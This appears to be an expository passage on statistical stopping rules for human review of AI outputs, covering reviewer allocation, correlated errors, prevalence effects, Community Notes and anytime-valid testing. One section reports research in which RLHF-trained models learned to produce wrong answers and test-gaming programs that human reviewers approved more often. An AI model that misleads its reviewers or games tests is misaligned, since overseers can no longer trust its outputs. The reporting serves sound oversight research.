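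The benefit of a judgment must also outweigh the delay it causes for every output behind it in the queue. Suppose each judgment takes reviewer time worth 1, and each waiting output loses 0.05 in value for every judgment made ahead of it. With ten outputs waiting, a judgment must be worth more than 1.5, and A is worth reviewing. With forty waiting, the threshold is 3, and the team should block A and move on. These thresholds are too low, since outputs that arrive before the queue clears also have to wait. A stopping rule that ignores the queue will therefore lead to too many judgments when the team is busy.

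Most methods for allocating a labelling budget assume a fixed list of tasks. *Efficient crowdsourcing of crowd-generated microtasks* (2019) addresses the case where workers also propose new tasks, so a fixed budget has to cover a growing list. It builds on the optimistic knowledge gradient, a rule that Chen, Lin and Zhou developed for fixed lists.

### Rules for choosing the next output

An older approach is selective repeated labelling, which requests extra labels only for some items, usually those whose current label is least certain. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis studied repeated labelling in 2008 for training data, where the same money can buy labels for new items or more labels for old ones. Karger, Oh and Shah (2013) report in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* that the extensive 2008 experiments showed repeated labels can be a considerable advantage.

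A measure of uncertainty has to reflect both the number of votes and how they split. If every level of agreement among reviewers is equally plausible before the vote, a 3–2 split leaves a 34% chance that most reviewers would take the other side. A 30–20 split, with the same proportions, leaves an 8% chance. Even a sound measure of uncertainty would rank A ahead of B in the example above, because it doesn't account for how serious the errors would be or whether another judgment could change the decision.

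The knowledge gradient instead picks the item whose next label has the highest expected value. Chen and colleagues show that this rule can get stuck. In their model, an item's correct label is the one most workers would choose, and all errors are equally costly. Suppose three items have votes of 2–0, 1–1 and 1–0, and the team can buy one more label. With a uniform prior, the label would raise expected accuracy by 3/16 on the tied item and would not change it on the other two. In general, a single label has value in this model only when the votes are tied.

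After one label per item there are no ties left, so the next label on any item has a value of zero. If the rule then picks the first item on the list, it will keep labelling that item until the budget runs out. Choosing at random among the zero-value items avoids this, but in simulations it was only slightly better than assigning all labels at random.

The optimistic knowledge gradient scores each item by the better of the next label's two possible results, instead of their average. In the example, the 2–0 item scores 1/16, the tied item 3/16 and the 1–0 item 1/8. An item's score is always positive but shrinks toward zero as the item gets more labels, so the rule eventually returns to every item. Chen and colleagues prove that the rule's accuracy therefore approaches 100% as the budget grows, if all workers are equally reliable.

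These scores aren't values in the strict sense, because without a tie, the better result is a label that agrees with the current majority, which increases confidence but changes no decision. The rule is a substitute for planning ahead that takes less computation. It gives A, B and C scores of 3.3, 6.3 and 0.75, which puts them in the same order as the longer plans do.

In a simulation with 21 items, the share of workers who would label an item positive ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. With an average of five labels per item, the rule gave fewer labels to the most ambiguous items than to moderately ambiguous ones, such as those with a share of 0.4 or 0.6. The evenly split item got the most labels only when the average was fifty, because the other items had enough by then.

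Chen and colleagues also tested the rule on the 800 sentence pairs that Li and colleagues used. When the rule accounted for each worker's reliability, it reached 92.05% accuracy with 40% of the labels, and it was much more accurate than the alternatives at small budgets. When the rule treated all workers alike, a selective repeated labelling method called "new labeling uncertainty" also did well, and a much slower planning method did slightly better. Uncertainty is a reasonable guide when all errors count equally, as they did here.

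The results of Li and colleagues look less favourable. With the same number of labels on the same sentence pairs, the optimistic rule reached 82.5%, the ordinary knowledge gradient 86.9% and Ada-SPRT 92.1%. But Li and colleagues used the first two rules only to choose workers, and took the number of labels for each pair from Ada-SPRT. Their comparison is therefore weak evidence about how well the optimistic rule would choose between outputs in a review queue.

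In most of Chen and colleagues' simulations, the allocation rule worked about as well with a uniform prior as with the true one. But when one label was much more common, the rule needed at least 16 labels per item to make up for the wrong prior. Outputs from a capable model are mostly good, so a review team should base its prior on a realistic failure rate.

### How much adapting to the judgments can save

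An adaptive rule has to wait for some judgments before it can assign others, whereas a fixed-size review can assign all the work at once. Two theorems that Sewoong Oh co-authored appear to contradict each other on whether the judgments saved justify the wait.

Karger and colleagues find little benefit in the worst case. In their model all tasks are equally hard, and each worker has the same accuracy on every task. Workers are fleeting, which means that each one completes a single batch of tasks and may never return. The quality of the crowd, *q*, is the average of (2 × accuracy − 1)² over workers, so it is 1 if every worker is perfect and 0 if they all guess. To keep the error rate below ε, a fixed assignment needs a number of judgments per task proportional to

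(1/*q*) log(1/ε).

It achieves this by giving more weight to workers who tend to agree with others. For the worst-case crowd of a given quality, the number of judgments needed grows at the same rate even with the best adaptive assignment, so adapting can save at most a constant factor.

Reducing the number of votes by a constant factor can still be worthwhile. In the earlier example, Wald's test needed less than half as many votes as a majority vote, and the theorem allows savings of that size.

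Some crowds also allow much larger savings than the worst case. Suppose 30% of workers are perfect and the rest guess. With ten judgments per task assigned in advance, some tasks go only to guessers, so the error rate can't fall below 0.5 × 0.7¹⁰, or 1.4%. Karger and colleagues describe an adaptive scheme that gives a whole group of tasks to one worker after another until two workers agree on every task. A guesser almost never matches another worker on every task in a large group, so the two who agree are almost certainly perfect. The scheme needs about 6.7 judgments per task on average, and its error rate approaches zero as the number of tasks grows. It fails if no worker is perfect, so it is a poor model for code review.

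*Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) finds a larger gain when tasks differ in difficulty. Each task has a value λᵢ, which is the square of the gap between the shares of perfectly reliable workers who would give each answer. (This λ is unrelated to the price of a judgment.) λᵢ is 1 if these workers would all agree and 0 if they would split evenly. As before, the number of judgments a task needs grows with 1/gap², which here is 1/λᵢ.

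A fixed assignment is made without knowing which tasks are hard, so every task must get as many judgments as the hardest one needs, a number proportional to 1/λ_min. An adaptive assignment can give each task roughly what it needs, so the average number of judgments per task is proportional to the average of 1/λᵢ. Khetan and Oh write this average as 1/λ, so the fixed assignment needs more judgments by a factor of λ/λ_min.

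For example, if λᵢ is 1 for a third of the tasks, 1/4 for another third and 1/16 for the rest, the three groups need judgments per task in the ratio 1:4:16. The average is 7 and the maximum is 16, so the predicted gain is 16/7, or about 2.3. In a simulation with 1,800 such tasks, in which 70% of workers guessed, the adaptive scheme reached an error rate of 0.2% with 180 judgments per task, while the fixed one needed 360. When three quarters of the tasks were easy, the predicted gain was 4.9, and the simulated gap widened roughly as predicted.

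The theorems reach different results because only one assumes that all tasks are equally hard. Workers are fleeting in both models, so that can't explain the difference. If all tasks are equally hard, λ equals λ_min, the predicted gain is 1, and the theorems agree. Karger and colleagues attributed their negative result to fleeting workers, and they expect adaptive schemes to help considerably when a team can identify good workers and use them again. A company whose own engineers review code of very uneven difficulty could benefit both from adapting to difficulty and from reusing its good reviewers.

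Khetan and Oh's scheme also limits waiting, because it works in rounds and reviewers can work in parallel within each round. It starts with a few judgments on every task. After each round it settles the tasks with clear results and carries the others over, and it at least doubles the judgments per task when it moves on to a harder group. But using it requires knowing the quality of the crowd and roughly how difficulty varies across tasks. The proof also assumes a very large number of tasks and exact knowledge of the average difficulty of the remaining tasks.

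The predicted gain from adapting also depends on how common the hardest tasks are. If a team tolerates errors on 5% of outputs and only 2% are very hard, a fixed assignment can get all of the very hard ones wrong and still meet the target. It then needs only enough judgments for the next hardest group, so adapting saves fewer judgments. Meeting the target this way is a poor choice if the hardest faults to see also do the most damage. The team should then weight those errors more heavily, which raises the value of judgments on outputs where it suspects them.

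## Why agreement among reviewers can mislead a stopping rule

The stopping rules described so far end a review early when reviewers agree, on the assumption that agreement is evidence that the verdict is correct. That assumption requires that reviewers err independently, that each is more likely right than wrong about this particular output, and that the output has a single right verdict. If all three conditions hold, a few matching votes are enough to justify stopping. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a paper on combining human and machine decisions, gives similar conditions for majority voting to work: accuracy above chance and errors that are not highly correlated.

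### Shared errors

Reviewers' errors are correlated if one reviewer is more likely to err on an output when another has erred on it. Suppose each reviewer errs on 20% of outputs. If two reviewers' errors are independent, both err on 4% of outputs. If their errors have a correlation ρ of 0.3, both err on 8.8%, so when one reviewer is wrong, the other is wrong 44% of the time.

Correlation makes the share of wrong votes vary more from output to output. With *n* reviewers who each err at rate *e*, the variance of that share is *e*(1 − *e*)(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. For *k* independent reviewers it is *e*(1 − *e*)/*k*. Setting the two equal and solving for *k* gives the effective number of judgments:

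*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

When the correlation between judgments is ρ = 0.3, ten judgments carry as much information as 2.7 independent ones. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that this effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, so at this correlation it stays below about 3.3 however many judgments are added.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation between AI judges was 0.39, so nine judges provided only as much evidence as 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten AI judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. These figures don't carry over to people, so a team has to measure the correlation among its own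 reviewers.

The effective number describes how much the vote share varies, not how often the majority is wrong. For example, two teams might each have reviewers who are right 80% of the time on average, with errors correlated at 0.3. The first team's reviewers are always right on 55% of outputs and right 56% of the time on the rest. The second team's reviewers are right 87% of the time on 91% of outputs, but only 10% of the time on the rest. With 11 votes per output, the majority is wrong on 16% of the first team's outputs and 9% of the second's. With 401 votes, the first team's error rate drops to 0.4%, while the second's stays at 9%.

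*Odds Law* proves the general result that, as votes accumulate, the majority's error rate approaches the share of cases in which a reviewer is more likely to be wrong than right. Correlation caused by hard outputs only means that more votes are needed, but misleading outputs set a minimum error rate that more votes can't remove.

### Outputs that fool most reviewers

Suppose a bad output fools 90% of reviewers. The lead-of-three rule, which stops once one verdict is three votes ahead, approves it with probability 1/(1 + (0.1/0.9)³), or 99.9%, after an average of 3.7 votes. An output that isn't misleading, and that 80% of reviewers judge correctly, takes an average of 4.8 votes, so the misleading output looks easier to judge. Rules that infer difficulty from the votes make the same mistake, because an output that is easy to judge would also produce a nine-to-one split.

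Requiring a larger lead hardly helps when some bad outputs mislead most reviewers. Suppose 10% of outputs are bad, a tenth of those mislead 90% of reviewers, and reviewers are right 80% of the time on everything else. Under the lead-of-three rule, 1.3% of cleared outputs are bad, and nearly nine in ten of those are misleading. Raising the required lead to five increases the average number of votes on ordinary outputs from 4.8 to 8.3, but 1.1% of cleared outputs are still bad. A team that believed all its outputs were ordinary would have expected the share of bad outputs among those cleared to fall from 0.17% to 0.01%.

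Training can produce misleading outputs even if nobody intends it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to score well on an automatic imitation of human approval. The study used two models with 7 billion parameters, which are small and old by today's standards. Thirty-five people had three minutes to check each answer about a long passage, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to check each program. The table shows how often these reviewers approved wrong outputs, on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

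| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong outputs approved before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | Predicted human verdicts on similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about a passage | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks themselves. On the passage questions, reviewers approved less than half of the wrong answers before training and more than half after. Voting starts to do harm once that rate passes half. If every wrong answer had fooled reviewers at the average rates in the first row, the lead-of-three rule would have approved 25% of them before training and 87% after.

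The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so less effort by the reviewers does not explain the change. People in a pilot study had written only 2.4 tests per program on average, all simple ones, and the training had rewarded programs that pass simple tests. Some faulty programs passed every test a student wrote. Another student with the same habits would probably have missed the same faults.

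Both time limits were short, and experts with more time might have done better. Wrong answers from models that Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness misled people far less often, so the problem came from rewarding approval.

### How well people check AI outputs

More recent experiments also find that people miss many faults. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. They could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent, but they found and fixed only 28 of 71 such defects.

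The share of people who caught the defect ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, with about a dozen people per task. Taken at face value, these rates mean a majority vote of three people would catch the easier defect 84% of the time and the harder one 2% of the time. Choosing better reviewers would help, since self-rated advanced programmers caught 57% of the defects and beginners caught 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

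Confidence was a poor guide to who had missed a defect. Participants who missed one rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases, so a rule that requires a second opinion only when the first reviewer feels unsure would skip most of these cases. Time was more informative. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average when they resolved the defect and 5.8 when they did not, though part of that difference may be the time it took to fix the defect.

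Experts also struggle when they check another reviewer's work. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos, and some of the assessments contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct assessments.

At these rates, adding experts to a majority vote would make it less likely to catch a planted error, because most experts miss one. The team can still learn from the votes if it weighs them correctly. An objection multiplies the odds of an error by 4.4, while an approval divides them by only 1.6. If the experts err independently, a sequential test with 5% error limits should therefore require seven approvals in a row before clearing an assessment. An erroneous assessment would receive seven in a row only 1.7% of the time (0.56⁷).

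### The queue changes the reviewers

Reviewers' error rates also depend on what else they see. When bad items are rare, people tend to say "good" more often and so miss a larger share of the bad ones. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. It matters more as models improve, because better models make fewer mistakes.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When the students knew that 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, they missed 51.1% of those images. Taking the majority of seven votes per image instead of a single vote raised the miss rate further, because the students had all adjusted to the same low rate and the majority vote counted that rate once per student.

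Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. One in five unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. A third of the images participants saw had known answers and came with feedback. Raising the share of cancerous images in this third from 20% to 50% reduced misses on the unlabelled images but increased false alarms.

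Recalibrating the votes also reduced misses. With the feedback images left at 20%, a majority of nine yes-or-no votes missed 28% of the cancerous cells. When participants gave probabilities instead, and the researchers corrected both the individual and the combined answers against the known answers, the group missed about 9% and raised false alarms on about 3% of the healthy cells. With these changes, adding votes reduced the misses again.

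A rule that chooses which outputs people see can cause a different bias. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) examined systems that let a model decide easy cases and send difficult ones to a person. Such systems tend to send people a disproportionate share of whichever class was rare in training. With chest X-rays, people received 10% of all cases but 38% to 48% of those with a collapsed lung, depending on the method.

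They then asked 226 people to classify 150 galaxy images as smooth or not smooth. People classified 62% of the smooth galaxies correctly when 90% of the images were smooth, 72% when half were, and 79% when only 10% were. Accuracy on smooth galaxies therefore fell as they became more common, the reverse of the prevalence effect. The participants received no feedback and did not know what share of the images were smooth. After a long run of identical answers, they were more likely to switch to a wrong one. Expectations could explain both results, since the students adjusted their answers to a rate they knew, while the galaxy classifiers may have expected a more even mix than they got.

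In either case, error rates measured on one queue may not hold on another. The allocation rules in the previous section skip outputs that look safe, so they change the mix of outputs that reviewers see. After switching to such a rule, a team should measure its reviewers' error rates again on the new queue before it recalculates how many votes to require.

The order of outputs may matter as well. In the coding experiment, people caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came between the failure and the defect. The numbers are small, but they fit an interview with Dissanayake and colleagues in which one person said they stopped checking after seeing the AI do a good job for a while.

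Long sessions are another concern. According to the summary of vigilance research in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), people detect fewer rare signals the longer they watch. Pesenti and colleagues saw no decline over 150 images, but they had chosen that number to avoid fatigue, so their result is weak evidence about someone reading code all day.

### When there is no single right verdict

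Reviewers can also disagree without any of them being wrong. They may interpret a vague criterion differently, or value different things in a summary or a piece of advice. *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) cites a study that collected 100 judgments per item on whether one sentence follows from another. In selected subsets of two datasets, the majority answer differed from the original label on 25% and 32% of the items. The original labels for these items came from the first few votes, and the larger samples showed that they were unstable.

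Suppose 60% of qualified reviewers would accept an output and 40% would reject it, however carefully they read it. The lead-of-three rule accepts it 77% of the time and rejects it 23% of the time, after about eight votes. Two separate reviews of the same output would end in opposite verdicts 35% of the time. More votes make the verdict more repeatable, but they only measure how reviewers are split. Estimating the 60% to within five percentage points takes about 370 votes.

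The team must then set a policy for handling a split. For example, it might block medical advice if more than 20% of clinicians object, but accept a writing style that 40% of readers dislike. Such a threshold gives the stopping rule a definite target again, and review can stop once there are enough votes to tell whether the share of objections is above or below it.

Reviewers can't tell from a vote tally whether a split comes from error or legitimate disagreement, but they can find out by exchanging reasons. If one reviewer shows that a program crashes and the others change their verdicts, the split came from error. If they agree on the facts but still disagree on the verdict, the criterion may need rewriting. Even unanimous reviewers may have misread the criterion. In *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021), which studied unclear instructions for crowd workers, the majority vote of nine workers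 was right less than half the time on ambiguous examples.

### Known answers and other kinds of evidence

A team can test the first two premises by adding unmarked outputs with known answers to the queue. If a reviewer misses 10 of 50 planted faults, the estimated miss rate is 20%, with a standard error of 5.7 percentage points. The planted faults also let the team estimate the correlation between reviewers' errors. If two reviewers each miss 10 faults and 5 of those faults are the same, instead of the 2 expected from independent errors, the estimated correlation is 0.375. At that correlation, ten votes are worth 2.3 independent ones. A sample of 50 gives only a rough estimate, but it is better than assuming the correlation is zero.

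The team can choose reviewers who rarely miss the same things. Lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.3 to 0.1 raises the value of ten votes from 2.7 independent votes to 5.3. Planted faults give information only about the kinds of fault someone thought to plant, and reviewing them takes time away from real outputs.

For outputs that fool most people, a different kind of evidence helps more than extra votes. In the earlier example, 1.3% of the outputs cleared by the lead-of-three rule were bad. If the team also ran a test that caught half of the bad outputs, whether or not they looked convincing, and never failed a good one, that share would fall to 0.6%. Three and a half extra votes per output lowered it only to 1.1%. In the programming task that Wen and colleagues used, the full set of tests, averaging 34 per problem, caught faulty programs that had passed all the students'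 own tests.

The new evidence has to come from a check that fails for different reasons than the reviewers do. The automatic checks in the coding experiment would have added nothing because every hidden defect had already passed them. An expert who reads the same convincing explanation as everyone else may also add little. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) finds that fluent wording and citations can hide factual errors from readers. Running the code or opening the cited source is more likely to expose such an error than asking another person to read the text.

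### Agreement among people who usually disagree

Community Notes, a large-scale system on the social network X, requires a stricter form of agreement. Volunteers propose notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. An algorithm shows a note to everyone only if it finds agreement among raters who normally disagree. Meta's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025) describes a similar requirement for notes on its platforms.

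X's algorithm models each rating as

μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ,

where μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, *i*ᵤ is the rater's generosity and *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness. The product *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ is large when the note suits the rater's viewpoint. The algorithm estimates all these terms from past ratings and bases a note's status mainly on *i*ₙ, so approval that comes only from a shared viewpoint counts for little.

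As a simplified example, suppose μ and *i*ᵤ are zero and the raters fall into two camps, with *f*ᵤ equal to 1 and −1. A slanted note appeals to 90% of the first camp and 20% of the second, and a balanced note appeals to 80% of both. If eight of the ten raters come from the first camp, the expected approval rates are nearly equal, at 76% for the slanted note and 80% for the balanced one. But the slanted note's helpfulness is only 0.55, midway between the two camps' approval rates, and the balanced note's is 0.80.

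Since September 2025, AI systems have also been able to propose notes, while people still do all the rating that decides which notes appear. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by people who work on the system, describes its rules as of June 2026. A new AI writer must first pass automatic quality checks on 50 notes. After that, its daily limit depends on how people rate its notes. The limit is 50 if its notes rated Helpful outnumber those rated Not Helpful by 10% of its total, and 500 if the margin is 20%.

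Notes generally need at least ten ratings to become Helpful and five to become Not Helpful. Otherwise they stay unresolved, at "Needs More Ratings", and don't appear to the public. In June, 54% of unresolved notes had fewer than ten ratings. In March 2025, X added a minimum delay so notes that meet the criteria can collect more ratings before they appear.

The largest AI writer, run by X's own team, also uses an early stopping rule. A model checks incoming ratings every minute and deletes notes that are unlikely to become Helpful. It can delete a note after three ratings if its confidence is very high, and from five ratings onward it uses its normal threshold. The rule can delete a useful note by mistake, but it can't publish a bad one because human raters must still approve a note before it appears. This writer produced 52% of the notes rated Helpful in June while using 22% of all ratings,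 though selecting promising posts and filtering drafts also contributed.

Helpful status also depends on how many people see a note in time. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) found that 18.0% of AI-written notes became Helpful between September 2025 and March 2026, more than double the rate for human-written ones. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), a field test of one AI writer, AI notes had the lower rate, at 13.07% compared with 18.02% for human notes. The test's AI notes tended to arrive later and collect fewer ratings, which the algorithm penalises. The human rates also differ by a factor of two between the studies, which probably used different kinds of human notes for comparison.

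Requiring agreement across viewpoints removes errors that come from taking sides, but not errors that both sides share. In the two-camp example, a false note that convinces 90% of each camp gets a helpfulness of 0.90, the highest of the three. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), a design paper from before the launch, warned that the algorithm might give too much weight to the polish of AI-written notes.

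One of the two models behind X's AI writer is trained to produce notes that people will find helpful, and other models trained on past ratings filter its drafts. This resembles the setup in which Wen and colleagues found that wrong answers became more convincing. The notes may still be accurate, since the writer also searches for sources and raters can check them. Miller and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 97% of sampled notes about COVID-19 and vaccines were judged entirely accurate, but it appeared in 2024, before AI writers joined. Their own evaluation counts Helpful notes, ratings and views, which could all rise without the notes becoming more accurate.

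The algorithm has one safeguard against errors that most raters miss. *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), a change to X's documentation, describes a higher threshold for notes that receive more "Incorrect" ratings than expected from raters who are unlikely to give them. A few surprising objections can therefore outweigh many routine approvals. A code review team could similarly test a change whenever a reviewer who seldom objects reports a specific fault, even if approvals are already three ahead.

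## When enough outputs have been judged to rate a model

To rate a model, reviewers judge many of its outputs, usually once each, until the verdicts support a claim about its failure rate. Suppose a team wants to claim that fewer than 1% of a model's outputs are bad, and accepts a 5% risk of making this claim about a model whose failure rate is 1% or more. For now, assume the team draws outputs at random and every judgment is correct.

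### Looking more than once

In the simplest plan, a fixed-size test, the team judges 299 outputs and makes the claim only if none is bad. A model with a 1% failure rate passes with probability 0.99²⁹⁹, or 4.95%. The team could instead plan to judge 473 outputs and allow one bad output, or judge 628 and allow two. Under either plan, the same model would also pass with probability just under 5%.

Using the plans in turn raises the risk of passing a model that should fail. Suppose the team judges 299 outputs, finds a bad one, and goes on to 473. If it finds another, it goes on to 628. A model with a 1% failure rate then has three chances to pass, and it passes 9.3% of the time. Each plan limits this risk to 5% only if the team would have stopped at that plan's number of outputs whatever it found.

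Medical researchers have the same problem when they check the results of a trial every few months. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, credit a two-page note by McPherson with making the problem clear to doctors. Four years after that note, Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, surveyed the organisers of 40 cancer trials. Thirty-three had analysed results while the trial was running, but 22 of the 38 who answered a further question had no rule for stopping early.

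Pocock also calculated how repeated checks raise the error rate. In the table, two treatments are equally good, and investigators test the accumulated results at equal intervals. They stop at the first result significant at the 5% level, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference that large in at most 5% of single tests.

| Number of looks | Chance of a false positive | Level per look that restores 5% overall |
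|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

Recent simulations are consistent with this. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) reports a false positive rate of 14.2% with five looks, and *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) reports 37.6% with 100 looks. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) points out that the rate reaches 100% with unlimited data, because chance eventually produces a result beyond any fixed significance level.

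The third column gives Pocock's correction, which applies a stricter significance level at every look and so makes real differences harder to detect. Skovlund (1998), in *Interim Analyses of Survival Data in Cancer Clinical Trials*, found that with five looks, a trial designed to detect a real difference 80% of the time detected it only 72% of the time, unless it could enrol about 20% more patients. A rule by O'Brien and Fleming loses almost no power because it is very strict at the first of five looks (0.0005%) and close to the usual level at the last (4.17%), but it rarely stops a trial very early. With both rules, investigators must decide in advance how many times they will look.

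Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) apply Pocock's method to AI benchmarks in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics). They tested several stopping rules by replaying results for 206 models that handle both images and text. Stopping once the 95% interval reached ±2.5 points saved 80% of the evaluation. Stopping when more examples barely narrowed the interval saved 44% and lost only 0.13 points of precision.

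The team also compared about 1,000 pairs of models, stopping each comparison when the difference was significant. This method separated 76% of the pairs, whereas a fixed sample of about 1,200 examples separated 55%. Part of the advantage comes from extra data, because the adaptive method could use the full benchmark of about 14,400 examples. The team did not correct for multiple comparisons, so the results give little indication of how reliable a full ranking would be.

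Arviv and colleagues needed 50% of the full evaluation to measure every model's score to within ±2 points. They needed 30% when they dropped each model as soon as they were confident it scored below 60 points and measured the others to that precision. A review team that only needs to know whether a model meets a limit can likewise stop long before it has a precise failure rate.

Their method assumes that the test statistic roughly follows a bell curve. This is a poor assumption for rare failures, since 300 outputs from a model with a 1% failure rate contain only three bad ones on average. A different approach handles rare failures exactly and doesn't require planning the interim checks.

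### Evidence as a bet

An imaginary bettor bets against the hypothesis that at least 1% of the outputs are bad. The bettor starts with 1 unit of money and, before each judgment, stakes a share *s* of their current money on the output being good. The odds are fair for a failure rate of exactly 1%, so a stake of 99 wins 1. A good output multiplies the money by 1 + *s*/99, and a bad one multiplies it by 1 − *s*.

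If the hypothesis is true, the bets are fair at best, so no choice of stakes or stopping time can raise the bettor's expected money above 1. This makes the bettor's money an e-process, a running measure of evidence against the hypothesis.

Ville's inequality turns this into an error limit. If the hypothesis is true, the probability that an e-process ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To see why, suppose the bettor quits on reaching 20. The expected final amount is at least 20 times the probability of reaching 20, and it is also at most 1, so that probability is at most 1/20.

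The team can therefore make its claim when the money reaches 20, with a risk of at most 5%. Such a test is anytime-valid, meaning its error limit holds whenever the team chooses to stop. The team can check the total after every judgment, stop when the budget runs out, or resume the next week.

The boldest bettor stakes everything each time, so each good output multiplies the money by 100/99. The bettor has 19.98 after 298 good outputs and passes 20 after 299, the same number the fixed-size test required. Both results are close to the rule of thumb that zero failures in *n* outputs bounds the failure rate at about 3/*n*. That bound is the highest failure rate *p* that gives at least a 5% chance of *n* good outputs in a row. It solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* is about 3/*n* because −ln 0.05 is 2.996.

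But the boldest bettor loses all their money on a single bad output. Even if a model's failure rate is only 0.1%, in 26% of reviews this happens before the money reaches 20. The bettor can hedge by staking less or by dividing the initial money among many different stakes. The table shows how many outputs each approach needs to reach 20 when some of those outputs are bad.

| Stake on each output | None bad | One bad | Two bad |
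|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 299 | Never | Never |
| 90% | 332 | 587 | 842 |
| 50% | 595 | 734 | 872 |
| Initial money divided evenly among all stakes | 449 | 683 | 882 |
| Fixed-size test planned for that number of bad outputs | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Dividing the money needs 40% to 50% more outputs than the right fixed-size test, but the team doesn't have to guess how many bad outputs it will find. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* explains that a similar mixture needs a larger sample because it uses part of its error budget on effects far from those that actually occur.

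If the team had a good guess at the failure rate, it could use the Kelly criterion to choose the stake that makes the money grow fastest in the long run. The best stake is 1 − *p*/0.01, or 90% if *p* is 0.1% and 50% if *p* is 0.5%. With these stakes, the money reaches 20 after an average of about 445 outputs in the first case and 1,940 in the second. The claim takes much longer to support for the second model because its failure rate is closer to the limit. Staking 90% on the second model's outputs would make the money shrink in the long run, so the review might never support the claim even though it is true.

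### From a bet to an interval

The same method can produce an interval for the failure rate. The team runs a separate bet against every candidate rate and crosses off a candidate once the bet against it reaches 20. After each judgment, the remaining candidates form the interval. The true rate is one of the candidates, and the team has at most a 5% chance of ever crossing it off. The result is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with a stated probability, here at least 95%, that every one contains the true value.

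With the boldest bets, the upper end of the interval is about 3/*n* after *n* outputs, as long as all of them are good. It falls to 3% after 100 outputs, 1% after 299 and 0.3% after 1,000, and the team can keep checking it along the way without any correction. But if the 151st output is bad, the bound stays at 2% no matter how many good outputs follow. Hedged bets give a higher bound at first, but that bound can keep falling after a bad output.

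*CELEUS* (2026) uses hedged bets of this kind to measure how often language models answer wrongly. A smaller model's predictions stand in for answers not yet checked and guide which answers to check next. To get an interval five percentage points wide on three benchmarks of 68,221 to 127,600 questions, the method needed 3,156 to 5,840 labels, 54% to 62% fewer than standard betting intervals with random sampling. A version without the smaller model saved 37% to 46%.

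These savings are relative to another anytime-valid method. A fixed-size random sample needs at most about 1,540 labels for an approximate 95% interval of the same width. A team that only wants a certain width can therefore need fewer labels if it fixes the sample size in advance. Anytime-valid methods are more useful when the team wants to stop as soon as a model is clearly above or below a limit.

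In the study's artificial test with a 5% error limit, the intervals of an earlier method, Cer-Eval, missed the true value 16.1% of the time at the stopping point, compared with 2.1% for *CELEUS*. Cer-Eval's guarantee covers only groups of questions fixed in advance, but it used the same data to form the groups and to calculate the interval.

A small pool of outputs limits how precisely the new method can estimate a model's failure rate on future outputs. The method widens the interval to allow for the difference between the pool and the population it came from. By its formula, a pool of 1,000 outputs adds 4.7 percentage points to each side, even if reviewers judge all of them. An interval five points wide requires a pool of at least about 3,500 outputs. If the team only wants the failure rate among the outputs already in the pool, it can drop this allowance.

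Separate claims about each category of output require more reviewed outputs than one claim about the overall rate. In *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, Hait (2026) shows that in a simple case with *J* equal categories, separate guarantees require at least *J* times as many observations. For example, a team might want to claim a failure rate below 1% for each of four kinds of code change, with a total risk of error of 5%. If it divides the risk equally, it needs 437 good outputs of each kind, or 1,748 in all, compared with 299 for a single claim about the overall rate. A team should therefore decide before the review whether it needs to rate each category or only the model as a whole.

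### Stopping when the estimate is precise

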